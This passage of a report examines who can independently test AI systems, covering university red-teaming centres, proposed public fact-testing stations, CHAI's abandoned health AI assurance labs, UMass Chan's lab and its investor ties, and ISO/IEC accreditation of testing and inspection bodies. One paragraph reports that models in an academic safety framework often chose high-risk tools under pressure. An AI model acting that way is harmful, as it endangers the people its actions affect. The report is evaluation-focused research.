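A $25,000 gift seems unlikely to keep a professor silent, but the wider relationship with Microsoft matters more. Tseng came to Washington in spring 2026 from a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she worked on the company's AI safety efforts, and many young researchers would like to move from a university to Microsoft. On the day it launched EXTRA, Microsoft also announced a new in-house security lab, for which it had hired the team that won a US defence agency's AI Cyber Challenge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat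 AI-Enabled Threats* (2026). This ability to hire gives Microsoft more influence over the field than its gifts alone would.

Public funding does not keep developers out of the work either. AIMSEC organised its October workshop with Microsoft Research to define shared standards for evaluating AI agents. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes how NIST itself is developing adversarial testing methods with the company. Zico Kolter, one of AIMSEC's professors, has sat on OpenAI's board. Developers know their systems best, and tests designed without them might be naive. But a developer that helps write a test may prefer questions its systems can already answer, and Kolter would have to stand aside if the centre ever graded an OpenAI model.

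### What a university brings

Microsoft argues for EXTRA on the grounds that no internal team can cover every language, region and technical field. A large university already employs experts in most of these. AIMSEC's researchers include a computer security specialist and someone who builds models to predict how kidney disease progresses. Medical schools can add clinicians who would notice a dangerous answer that a programmer might miss.

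Some universities were also red teaming before chatbots became common. The University at Albany opened its Center for Advanced Red Teaming in 2019 and has run exercises for governments and companies on four continents (Nolan, 2024, *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*).

One academic framework tests AI models in 5,874 scenarios involving cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and self-replicating systems, and adds pressures such as scarce resources. Under pressure, models often chose high-risk tools even when they lacked the ability to use them, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. A test of capabilities alone would have missed that. Muse Spark, the Meta model in the title, was less prone to such choices than other leading models. If a developer runs the framework on its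 own model, though, the assessment is still first-party rather than independent, even though academics designed the framework.

Tenure, the permanent appointment that senior professors hold, is a rarer asset. A tenured professor who publishes an embarrassing result about a sponsor may lose the next grant but will keep the job, whereas a commercial tester that loses its main client may have to close. Tenure doesn't protect the doctoral students and postdocs who tend to do much of the testing and may soon apply to the sponsor for jobs.

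Academics also expect to publish. Kim and colleagues put their whole procedure online for others to use, and AIMSEC released MARS as open-source software. In a commercial audit, the client might well own both. But academic publication serves other researchers more than buyers. To protect the people they interviewed, Kim and colleagues did not name the firm or the agency and limited what they revealed about each. That is proper research ethics, but it means someone applying for housing can't find out whether the agency is theirs.

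### What works against a university

AIMSEC's publication list is consistent with the concern that academic careers reward new methods more than repeat testing. But a city that bought version 3.2 of a chatbot needs someone to repeat the test on version 3.3.

Student turnover makes tests even harder to repeat. The doctoral student who builds a test may be the only person who fully understands its code, and will leave after about five years, often sooner. Kim and colleagues found that the two organisations they studied lost knowledge of past work when people left, and a university lab would too. Permanent technical staff would fix this, but they are hard to hire on a two-year grant.

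Sponsors can also gradually turn a lab into a consultancy. The AI Assurance Lab at the University of Melbourne offers companies feasibility studies by students, advice on gaps in their methods, and researchers who will work inside the company on "industry-defined projects". It describes itself as "client-focused" in the university's *Industry engagement*. This is honest work and may do more practical good than another paper. But when the client defines the project, the university gives up some of the freedom that made it attractive as a host, and a researcher who spends a year inside a firm is badly placed to audit it afterwards.

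Legal risk is harder for outsiders to see. A researcher who tests a commercial model without permission may break the developer's terms of use, and publishing an attack may prompt a letter from the developer's lawyers. Tenure doesn't protect a professor from a lawsuit. Because a lawsuit could cost the university money, its lawyers may advise against the riskiest tests, which can be the most informative. An invitation from the developer removes most of this risk, which gives researchers another reason to prefer testing models from companies that welcome them.

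### Testing stations for facts

In *Toward University AI Testing Stations* (2026), the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins proposes a different job for universities. They would employ scholars to test whether AI models get the facts right in the scholars' own fields, and would publish every result, including the failures. Robbins argues that calls for independent testing have focused mostly on safety and loss of control, while the public has no reliable way to learn where a chatbot's facts come from.

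AI companies already hire experts to grade answers, but they keep the results to themselves. Robbins also thinks the companies have the wrong goal. A model is more likely to get a fact right if the fact appears on many pages of its training text, so its answers tend towards the consensus. A new study of a cancer treatment is only one page among billions, but a university oncologist may know that the consensus is out of date.

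Robbins takes her precedent from fertiliser testing. In the nineteenth century American farmers couldn't tell what was in the fertiliser they bought, and state legislatures paid university experiment stations to find out. In 1887 Congress passed the Hatch Act, which funded a station in every state. Robbins wants public money again because it would buy comparisons between products, which no company will supply about itself. She expects good companies to support the idea, since a firm that invests in accuracy wants its customers to be able to recognise it.

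A consortium led from the University of Illinois already does something similar for farmers. It tests how well public chatbots understand agronomy, using questions based on thousands of documents from universities' farm advisory services. The best models did well in the first release, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture (2026), though the consortium's director warned that answering farmers' real questions takes more than the test covers.

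The precedent is an imperfect guide because a bag of fertiliser stays the same after a chemist tests it, while a chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question and the model behind it may be gone in a few months. The stations would also constantly need new questions, because developers can train on the ones the stations publish. This work would never end, so it would need permanent staff and funding.

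The amount of money is not the main difficulty. If the stations asked ten models 200 questions on each of 50 subjects four times a year, they would have 400,000 answers to grade. At five minutes per answer, grading would take about 33,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 20 full-time scholars. AIMSEC's $3 million a year would pay each of them $150,000, before overheads and the cost of writing the questions.

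The strongest practical objection is that this money would have to be renewed every year, and the programme Robbins holds up as a model shows how uncertain annual funding is. The president's budget request would eliminate Hatch Act funding, according to *FANR Focus Apr 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU). Congress may well refuse. But if stations that have served farmers in every state for more than a century have to defend their budget, new ones that publish the mistakes of powerful companies could expect a harder time. A levy on developers, paid into a common pool, would be steadier than an annual appropriation, though Congress or the states would first have to pass it over the objections of companies whose mistakes had been published.

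## Health AI assurance labs at American medical schools

Two years before Robbins proposed her testing stations, a group of doctors, researchers and federal officials published a similar plan for medical AI, *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively and monitor its effects on care. They wanted government and industry to support a network of labs that would test models by agreed methods and share the reports widely.

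Two of the nine authors were federal officials: Troy Tazbaz of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health IT. Another, Brian Anderson, became the first chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospital systems, technology companies and startups. CHAI took up the plan. The paper had proposed starting with a few labs trying different approaches, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. But in March 2024 Anderson expected about 30 labs to open that year, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

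### Hospitals as hosts

Duke's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* describes an early plan to put labs at Duke, the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and other member institutions. A startup testing a model that detects heart failure, for example, needs thousands of patient records with known outcomes. Academic medical centres (medical schools and their hospitals) have these records, as well as cardiologists to judge the model's answers. *The New Gravity*, a 2026 paper on academic medicine, adds that these centres can bring in ethicists, lawyers and sociologists to study how a model affects clinicians and patients.

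In Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, John Halamka, the organization's president and a co-author of the plan, described problems with two alternatives. Small hospitals would lose out if every hospital had to build its own lab, and commercial labs run by large AI developers would be ethically awkward.

But academic medical centres also have commercial interests in AI. In 2024, Halamka said Mayo already had a lab that tested both commercial algorithms and its own, Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. A hospital that develops its own algorithm has a reason to rate a rival's poorly, and might learn how the rival's product works by testing it. If the hospital has already bought the product, a poor result means admitting to a bad purchase. If it owns shares in the developer, it profits from a good result. The hospitals that know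 most about AI are probably also the most likely to have these conflicts of interest.

### One model at two hospitals

Even a perfectly impartial national lab couldn't tell every hospital what it needs to know. Suppose a lab finds that a model for detecting a heart condition has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 patients who have the condition and clears 90 of every 100 who don't. Two hospitals each use the model on 1,000 patients. One is a specialist heart centre, where 20% of patients have the condition, and the other is a community hospital, where 2% do.

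| | Heart centre | Community hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 / 260 = 69% | 18 / 116 = 16% |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. With prevalence p, it equals (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)). About seven in ten alerts at the heart centre are correct. The community hospital gets more than five false alarms for every real case, so doctors may ignore the alerts or order follow-up tests for 98 people who don't need them.

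The community hospital could work this out without testing the model again, as long as it knows how common the condition is among its patients. The stronger reason for local testing is that sensitivity and specificity can change too. *The New Gravity* describes a pneumonia model that had partly learned to recognise hospital-specific features of the images, because these were correlated with how common the disease was at each hospital. A model like that may do badly at a new hospital. *The potential for artificial intelligence to transform healthcare* cites several studies that found the Epic Sepsis Model's performance differed between locations and got worse over time. Even FDA-cleared products may do much worse outside the settings where they were developed, according to *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide*.

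If specificity at the community hospital were 80%, the model would wrongly flag 196 patients and its positive predictive value would fall to 8%. The hospital could discover this only by testing the model on its own patients. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said hospitals need to "validate it in the situation in which it's being used", according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024).

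Local validation is difficult for small hospitals. The community hospital's 1,000 patients include only 20 with the condition, so a single extra miss would lower the measured sensitivity from 90% to 85%. Someone would also have to establish the correct diagnosis for each patient. A national lab with large data sets could at least rule out models that do badly everywhere. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* presented its labs as a complement to local validation, which seems right.

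### What CHAI asked of a lab

In October 2024, CHAI published an outline of its draft rules for certifying labs. It had worked with the accreditation body ANAB and several emerging labs to base the competence rules on ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. The data rules drew on the FDA's draft guidance on real-world medical records. The draft also required labs to disclose conflicts of interest with model developers and to protect data and intellectual property (CHAI, 2024).

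Anderson described a stricter rule on conflicts to Healthcare Dive, under which CHAI would verify that labs had no financial connection with developers. CHAI would also check that labs had the staff, infrastructure and diverse test data to do the work. A hospital that owns shares in a developer could meet a disclosure rule by reporting the shares, but it would fail this one.

CHAI's certificate would also not have been accreditation by ANAB, which only helped draft the framework. CHAI had a conflict of interest as a certifier, because some of the hospitals likely to host labs were paying it. Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged it $1.25 million, and some startups agreed to share revenue with it instead of paying a membership fee, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

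The final rules, released in April 2025, were looser. Hill (2025), in *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook*, set them out for "assurance service providers", which can include companies that sell software for managing AI. The rules require a SOC 2 Type II report instead of conformity with ISO/IEC 17025. For this report, an outside auditor examines how well a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality worked over a period. The report is useful for anyone handling patient records, but it does not assess how well a company tests diagnostic models.

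The handbook defines competence as the ability to produce accurate and replicable results. To show that its work is consistent, a provider could submit its written policies, point to the software platform it uses, or offer "other reasonable means", and CHAI would judge each case separately. Providers that issue validation reports also had to use CHAI's testing frameworks, such as the one for models that predict sepsis. The handbook does not require proficiency testing, so CHAI would not have known whether two certified providers would give the same model the same score. Anderson had expected CHAI's members to worry about differences between labs, because developers could pick the lab that gave the best result, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*.

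Hill provides a checklist for data quality. A provider that keeps its own data sets answers yes or no to statements about them, for instance that they represent diverse populations, are regularly updated and have documented origins, and attaches evidence such as a demographic breakdown. The weakness is that the developer, as the customer, writes the specification for the test data and accepts their quality. Its job is to define a data set that will "generate proof of their claims' validity". A developer whose model struggles with patients over 80 could ask for data on younger patients, and the provider could truthfully attest that the data met the specification.

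The conflict-of-interest policy relies mainly on disclosure. It bans payments tied to a particular result, undisclosed partnerships between developers and data suppliers, and the withholding of unfavourable data. An organisation that both supplies data and sells AI models must put a firewall between the two activities. It may still own part of the developer whose model it helps to test. A provider would get a written warning for a first violation, lose its listing for three months for a second, and be removed for a third, with a chance to reapply after a year.

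CHAI also dropped its promise that evaluation results would be public. Under the handbook, publication is optional, and CHAI receives a confidential result only if the customer agrees in writing.

### The first provider, and a change of plan

In May 2025 CHAI announced its first certified provider for validating models, the software company BeeKeeperAI. The company would test heart-failure models on data from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. Its platform is an intermediary that runs a developer's model on patient data in a secure environment. This addresses fairly well the worry that hospitals would learn a competitor's secrets.

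It does less to address financial conflicts of interest. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that Mount Sinai was an investor in BeeKeeperAI, and that developers would pay for the tests and decide whether to publish the results. Because Mount Sinai's stake is in the testing company, it profits when more developers buy tests, whatever the results. That is less worrying than owning shares in the developers, but it still gives the hospital a reason to keep customers happy.

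BeeKeeperAI had no models to test at the time and none on the way. Its chief executive, Michael Blum, said that many startups were less ready than they claimed, and that for those already selling a product, another validation "could create waves for them". This is a serious problem for any voluntary scheme, because the companies that can afford a test may have the most to lose from one. The service also could not offer local validation, so the community hospital in the example above would still have had to test the model itself.

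By then CHAI had largely dropped the idea of labs. Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that the concept had collapsed early in President Trump's second term. He had assumed that doctors and nurses would want models tested before hospitals bought them, but they were more interested in monitoring the models already in use. One well-resourced hospital told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI turned to companies such as Signal1, which sells hospitals a system for tracking their AI tools. These companies may be very useful to hospitals, but they are not independent labs that check developers' claims.

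CHAI explained the change badly. In June 2025 Anderson told members that "the assurance labs are not dead", and he told journalists the new terminology was a matter of naming. As late as October, Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* credited CHAI with two assurance labs. Signal1 signed its certification agreement that month. In February 2026 CHAI asked its providers to immediately stop calling themselves certified, because it was replacing the scheme with a broader partner programme. So CHAI certified some companies for a while, but the network of certified university labs never opened.

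### The opposition, and CHAI's reply

Critics had attacked the plan from the start. Some, including Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in health startups, argued that CHAI's leaders came from incumbents such as Google, Microsoft and Mayo, which could then control who entered the market. At a hearing in May 2024, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican member of Congress, pointed out that Mayo had more than 200 AI deployments and employed some of CHAI's leaders. "It does not pass the smell test," she said. Tazbaz and Tripathi, who had joined CHAI's board as non-voting members, left the board in July.

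The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added to the suspicion in September, when its deputy secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the department would deliver a national network of assurance labs. Anderson said he had no idea what this meant. In December four Republican members of Congress, including Miller-Meeks, asked the department to withdraw its support. Fox reported that they objected in particular to labs that would charge fees and be "comprised of companies that compete".

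In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, wrote in the Washington Examiner that CHAI was trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body, and that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called CHAI a "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI afterwards.

Anderson replied that people had mistaken an interest in transparency for a wish to be a gatekeeper, and that CHAI had dealt with the government at the government's request. He was right in the narrow legal sense, since CHAI had no power to keep a product off the market, and O'Neill himself stressed that it had no regulatory authority. But if large hospitals had started requiring a CHAI certificate before buying anything, a startup would have needed one whatever the law said. The complaint that a startup shouldn't have to hand its product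 to a hospital that sells a rival one is stronger still, because it would apply even if CHAI had no influence.

It is unclear how much the politics mattered. If Anderson's dates are right, O'Neill and Makary were attacking a plan that CHAI had abandoned months earlier. But the letters from Congress and Trump's election came before the collapse, so they may have contributed. Anderson has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that CHAI listened to its members. Still, BeeKeeperAI's lack of orders supports him, since political opposition doesn't explain why developers didn't want testing.

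No national network exists at the end of 2026. The American Heart Association and the data company Dandelion Health have been working on something closer to the original idea, a lab to validate predictive models for heart disease and related conditions. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has launched an AI certification for health care providers, from large systems to small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). Hackensack Meridian Health was the first to earn it (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the Joint Commission's certification concerns how an organisation governs its AI.

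Anderson now says the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work. In *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, an interview with Hughes (2026), he discusses state "sandboxes", programmes for testing health AI, as a possible source of that proof. The JAMA paper described much the same gap almost three years ago.

### What UMass Chan tests

UMass Chan Medical School in Worcester, Massachusetts, didn't wait for CHAI. It launched its Health AI Assurance Laboratory in 2024 with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. The state awarded the lab $555,000, according to MITRE's *UMass Chan Health AI Assurance Lab*, and private investors added $137,000, according to Healthcare Innovation's *UMass Chan, Red Cell Partners Collaborate on AI Assurance* (2025). That was enough to start the lab but not to run it for long,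 so it needed paying customers.

A company packages its software to run inside the lab's own systems, where staff check it for unreliable behaviour and errors that could harm patients. They often use records from UMass Memorial Health, a group of hospitals in central Massachusetts. To test a tool that predicts heart complications in pregnant women, for example, they built a database of millions of electrocardiogram results from racially diverse patients, as described in Worcester Business Journal's *Making sure AI works*. Staff at the school's simulation centre also watch volunteers use new products to find out things a statistical test would miss, such as whether patients can follow the instructions and whether clinicians get enough information to make a decision.

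The lab asks for more access than most outside testers get. UMass Chan's *Eligibility Criteria* requires companies to share their training data so that staff can look for bias and try to reproduce the system. The lab's own data, however, are mostly local. A good result on patients in Worcester is close to a local validation for UMass Memorial, but a hospital in New Mexico would have to treat it as a promising sign and run its own test.

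Some of the work is narrower and easier to check. According to UMass Chan's *AI-Enabled CME Assessment*, the lab offers to assess AI tools that teach doctors, using 25 written scenarios from adult primary care. It looks for clinical errors, poor sources and promotional bias, and limits its findings to one version of one activity. Twenty-five scenarios are few, and a tool could pass them all and still give dangerous advice in another case, but the buyer at least knows what the lab tested.

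### An investor's products

In March 2025 UMass Chan signed a two-year agreement, announced in June, with Red Cell Partners, a Virginia firm that creates and invests in startups. The lab will "test, evaluate and certify" selected health AI products from Red Cell's portfolio, according to UMass Chan (2025). Red Cell supplies the products, and UMass Chan provides access to clinical data through its research informatics group. The school receives fees for its services and does the evaluations at cost.

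Red Cell has good reason to want honest results in private, since an investor would rather learn that a product doesn't work before putting another $5 million into it. Adrian Zai, who leads the lab with David McManus, says the aim is to quickly identify which tools are ready for use "and which are not". There would be little to object to if the reports only helped Red Cell decide what to fund.

Red Cell's certificates could mislead hospitals even if the lab is honest. If Red Cell submits five products, of which two do well and three do badly, and publicises only the two certificates, hospitals will see a perfect record. Neither announcement of the agreement includes a commitment to publish results or names the standard the lab will use to certify products.

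The lab also faces financial pressure. It charges at cost, so it makes no profit on tests, but the fees help pay for staff whom a small state grant can't support indefinitely. Zai described the partnership as a way to "create a feeder system of AI companies to come to us" and to build the lab's business model. A lab that hopes for a steady flow of companies from one investor will find it awkward to fail several of them in a row. UMass Chan also joined a Red Cell programme, Partners Advancing Critical Technologies, which is meant to get new technology into use faster.

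Red Cell Partners describes the work more broadly than UMass Chan does, saying that the two organisations will "evaluate, certify, and develop" products and use the school's data to help refine them. If the same people advise on a product and then certify it, they are judging their own work. A model tuned on UMass Memorial's records will probably get an inflated score if the lab tests it on the same records, or even on different patients from the same hospitals. The lab would need to withhold some data from developers, preferably data from another health system.

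To protect its assessments from this kind of conflict, the UMass Chan lab turns away companies that work with the university's own startup incubators, including the Massachusetts Medical Device Development Center. Yet UMass Chan's *The AI Assurance Lab* lists the same incubator, with its pitch coaching and access to funding, among the lab's key resources. The lab's rule against such companies is a good one, but Red Cell is also an incubator, and the reasons for caution seem at least as strong when the incubator pays for the tests.

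UMass Chan could fix much of this without giving up the fees. It could publish a list of every product Red Cell submits, with the version, the criteria and the result, and assign development and testing to different staff. Someone outside Red Cell could choose which products the lab examines. If the two-year agreement runs from its signing, it ends in March 2027, and the school could make these terms a condition of renewal.

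## Two accredited labs compared: a Polish research network and NVIDIA

CHAI based its draft rules for medical AI labs on ISO/IEC 17025 but left the standard out of the final version, so American hospitals never found out how much they could have learned from a lab's accreditation. Two accredited organisations that work on AI give some idea. The Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in Katowice, part of the Łukasiewicz Research Network of Polish state research institutes, has an accreditation for testing that doesn't cover AI. NVIDIA, the American company whose chips run many of the world's AI models, has an accreditation that does cover AI, but it inspects products that run on its own platform.

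### Accredited for cables and gas detectors

Poland's national accreditation body, the Polish Centre for Accreditation, first accredited the institute's testing laboratories in December 1999 and reissued the certificate under the institute's present name in July 2025 (*Certyfikat Akredytacji Nr AB 261*, 2025). The certificate confirms that the labs meet ISO/IEC 17025, and a separate document lists the work it covers.

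That 20-page document, the Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Zakres akredytacji Nr AB 261* (2026), lists the tests of five labs. Two, in Katowice and Białystok, test electromagnetic compatibility, meaning whether a device disturbs other equipment or is easily disturbed by it. For example, they can hit a device with electrostatic discharges of up to 30 kilovolts. A third lab bends, burns and soaks cables, and shakes electronic equipment or chills it to −70°C. The other two test gas detectors and electrical machinery, including mining equipment. One test measures how long a household carbon monoxide alarm takes to go off.

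None of these tests covers AI models or any other software. The scope includes computer equipment, but only for properties such as radio interference and electrical safety. If a city sent Katowice the server that runs its housing chatbot, the lab could issue an accredited report on the radio interference the server emits, but not on the chatbot's Spanish.

The labs have never been accredited for anything else, so this isn't a criticism of them. The institute may employ excellent AI researchers, but a test report from them would fall outside AB 261. A buyer who sees "Artificial Intelligence" in the institute's name and "ISO/IEC 17025" on its certificate could wrongly conclude that its AI testing is accredited. The Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Certyfikat Akredytacji Nr AC 053* (2025) also accredits the institute to certify products under ISO/IEC 17065, with a separate scope that a buyer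 would have to check.

### Adding a chatbot test to the scope

If the Katowice labs wanted to add a test of chatbot accuracy, they would have to meet a standard that is easiest to apply to physical measurements. Cybersecurity labs have already tried to apply it to software testing, and their experience is probably the best guide to the difficulties. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) examines one accredited lab, TELIGENCIA Labs in Tunis, which tests the security of connected products. The study lists the lab among its authors' affiliations, so its favorable findings deserve some caution. It also describes weaknesses that came up when assessors examined the lab, which are more believable because the authors had a reason to leave them out.

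A lab's first requirement is impartiality, so it has to identify commercial, financial and personal pressures on its judgement and remove or reduce them. The same rule applies to testing cables and chatbots, but a biased tester can do more harm with a chatbot because grading its answers is often a matter of opinion. A grader who wants to keep the customer happy has many chances to be generous when deciding whether an answer about housing benefit is "misleading", whereas a cable test checks only whether the insulation breaks down at a given voltage.

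The lab must then define the competence each role requires, train its staff, authorise them for particular tasks and keep monitoring them. The assessors in Tunis recommended more structured evidence of competence, including training based on ISO/IEC 19896-3, a standard for people who evaluate IT security. A chatbot lab would have less guidance, since Kalkar and colleagues found no established criteria for certifying individual AI evaluators. It could write its own criteria, but the accreditation body would need assessors able to judge their quality.

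Method validation is harder still. A lab that uses a published standard method only has to verify that it can carry the method out properly, and almost every line of the Katowice scope cites one. A lab that invents a method has to validate it, which means showing that it is fit for its intended use. For the 2,000-question chatbot test, the lab would need evidence that the questions resemble those tenants ask, that different graders agree, and that the developer hasn't trained the chatbot on the answers. Ideally it would also show that chatbots with higher scores give tenants better advice, but that would mean following real tenants for months, which few labs could afford.

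A valid method may stop being valid when its software changes. The Tunis lab uses software such as Nmap, which scans networks, and Wireshark, which records their traffic, and the study lists the exact version of each. A vibration table behaves much the same from year to year, but a new version of a scanner may find weaknesses that the old one missed. The lab therefore has to treat the software version as part of the method and decide which updates are large enough to require fresh validation. AI testers often use another AI model to grade the answers, so an update by that model's developer can in effect change the measuring instrument without the lab knowing.

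### Uncertainty and the meaning of a pass

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a testing lab to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. For a chatbot, part of that uncertainty is easy to calculate. If the lab asks 2,000 questions in Spanish and gets 81% correct answers, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions is 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 2,000), or about 1.7 percentage points either way. But the formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of what tenants ask. It also leaves out disagreement between graders, the effect of rewording a question, and the chance that the chatbot answers differently on another day. These could easily add more uncertainty than the choice of questions does, so a lab that reported only the formula's result would make its test look more precise than it was.

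The city also wants to know whether the chatbot passes, so the lab needs a decision rule, which specifies how it accounts for uncertainty when it declares that a product meets a requirement. The city's contract requires 90%. If the repaired chatbot scores 91%, with a margin of 1.3 points, it passes under a simple rule that compares only the score with the threshold. It doesn't pass under a strict rule that requires the whole range, from 89.7% to 92.3%, to be above 90%. The simple rule puts more of the risk of a mistake on the city and its tenants, while the strict rule puts more on the developer. Either may be reasonable, but the lab and the customer should agree on the rule before anyone knows the score.

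Much security testing doesn't produce a number. The Tunis lab gives verdicts of pass, fail or inconclusive. Yet its procedure for checking its own results used the normalised error, which divides the difference between two labs' measurements by their combined uncertainty. The lab presumably adopted this formula because measurement labs use it, but it made no sense for verdicts that aren't numbers. AI red teams would face the same problem, as their usual result is that an attack worked or that they found none that did.

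The Tunis study reports that written decision rules reduced ambiguous verdicts. The lab had assessed a product against the 41 applicable requirements of a European security standard for consumer devices. An index of ambiguous verdicts fell from 0.976 in the draft to 0.049 after review, which matches a drop from 40 unclear verdicts to two. Thirty-seven inconclusive results became passes.

That is a big improvement in clarity, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were accurate, because a lenient rule would also turn inconclusive results into passes. Checking the verdicts would require testing the same product independently or waiting to see whether attackers broke into it. The study presents the figures only as a description of one case and doesn't claim that other labs would get the same result.

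### Records, reports and return visits

Accredited labs must keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. A chatbot lab would have to save the questions, answers, settings, model version and graders' notes. Storing these costs little, and a careful lab would probably do it anyway. In Tunis, the assessors found that the lab didn't systematically mark which revision of a document was current. Even with perfect records, a test may not be repeatable, because the developer can withdraw the model. An AI lab should probably ask the developer to keep the tested version available for a fixed period, or state in the report that nobody will be able to check the result.

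The report must identify the item, the method and the results. If it declares that the item meets a requirement, it must also give the decision rule. The Tunis assessors noticed that clients were in effect declaring their own compliance by filling in checklists, and warned that this was not the same as a declaration by the lab. The same could easily happen in AI assurance, where a developer's answers to a questionnaire about its safeguards might appear in an accredited lab's report as if they were the lab's own test results.

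Finally, the accreditation body returns to check the labs. The current cycle for the Katowice labs runs from January 2023 to February 2027, and their scope is in its 27th issue, so it has changed about once a year since 1999. That is fast enough for testing cables, but AI developers now release new models every few weeks, and a lab that needed formal approval for each change to its tests would always be behind. Accreditation bodies can grant a flexible scope, which lets a lab update its methods within set limits and have the changes checked afterwards. An AI lab would almost certainly need a flexible scope, though this would also give it more room to make mistakes between visits.

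ISO/IEC 17025 could cover a narrow, repeatable test, such as measuring the accuracy of one version of a chatbot on a fixed set of questions. It fits open-ended red teaming less well, because red teaming depends on skill in trying things that nobody specified in advance. Some firms that test AI already hold accreditation for part of their work.

### Three types of inspection body, now two

NVIDIA's accreditation is for inspection, which often means judging documents instead of measuring anything. The standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17020, also classifies them by independence, which ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't do for labs.

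The 2012 edition defines three types of inspection body. Type A is a third party with no stake in the items it inspects. Type B is a separate part of an organisation that makes or uses such items, and it inspects only for that organisation. Type C also belongs to an organisation with a stake in the items, but it may sell its inspections to others and needn't be a separate unit.

An inspection body's own activities must fully meet the requirements for Type A status. ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), guidance from what was then the global association of accreditation bodies, explains that an organisation must remove a conflict and can't partly comply or compensate with extra controls.

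The edition published in March 2026 keeps Type A and merges the other two into "Type non-A", which ISO says reduces ambiguity. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) includes the text. A Type A body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or competing ones. The body also may not belong to a company that does. It may share owners with such a company only if the owners can't influence the outcome of an inspection.

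An inspection body that isn't Type A must keep responsibility for inspection adequately separate from its other work. The same person can't design and inspect the same item unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it and the exception doesn't compromise the results. This protects against engineers approving their own designs, but not against one manager overseeing both the designers and the inspectors.

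Buyers can see from the new label whether a body meets the strict test, but they learn less about how a body fails it, because one heading now covers both a factory's internal inspectors and a supplier that inspects its customers' products.

### What NVIDIA's inspectors check

ANAB accredited NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab on January 2, 2025, according to ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) for NVIDIA. In June 2025, it widened the scope to industrial, robotic and agricultural machines, according to ANAB (2025). On June 22, 2026, ANAB (2026) announced that the lab was its "first accredited inspection program for the safety of physical AI systems", meaning AI in machines such as robots and self-driving cars.

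The certificate also classes NVIDIA as a "Type C (second party) body", so it isn't an independent third party. Even "second party" is an awkward fit, since NVIDIA supplies the companies that make the products it inspects rather than buying those products.

The scope lists 11 fields of inspection, and in all of them the inspectors work by reviewing documentation. In nine, they compare the product with NVIDIA's own requirements, which NVIDIA based on published safety and security standards. The other two cover vehicle regulations and the use of AI in safety-related functions. For AI, the inspectors use ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with AI in road vehicles, and a technical report on AI and functional safety.

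One example is Agility's humanoid robot Digit, which moves goods in warehouses and factories. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*, Agility is building NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and Halos software into the system that detects people near the robot, and will take part in the inspection lab. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, an inspection begins with a meeting at which NVIDIA shares its checklists. The inspectors then carry out a series of audits, each ending with a list of open points, and write a report. A product that passes is "Halos Certified".

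This means that NVIDIA's experts read the design documents and found that they met the requirements for the parts inspected. It doesn't mean that Digit is safe to work beside, though a warehouse owner might read it that way. The inspection doesn't require anyone to walk in front of the robot, whereas the labs in Katowice, which have no expertise in AI, physically test cables by setting fire to them. NVIDIA explains that final certification by an outside agency is a separate assessment.

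### When the inspector sells the platform

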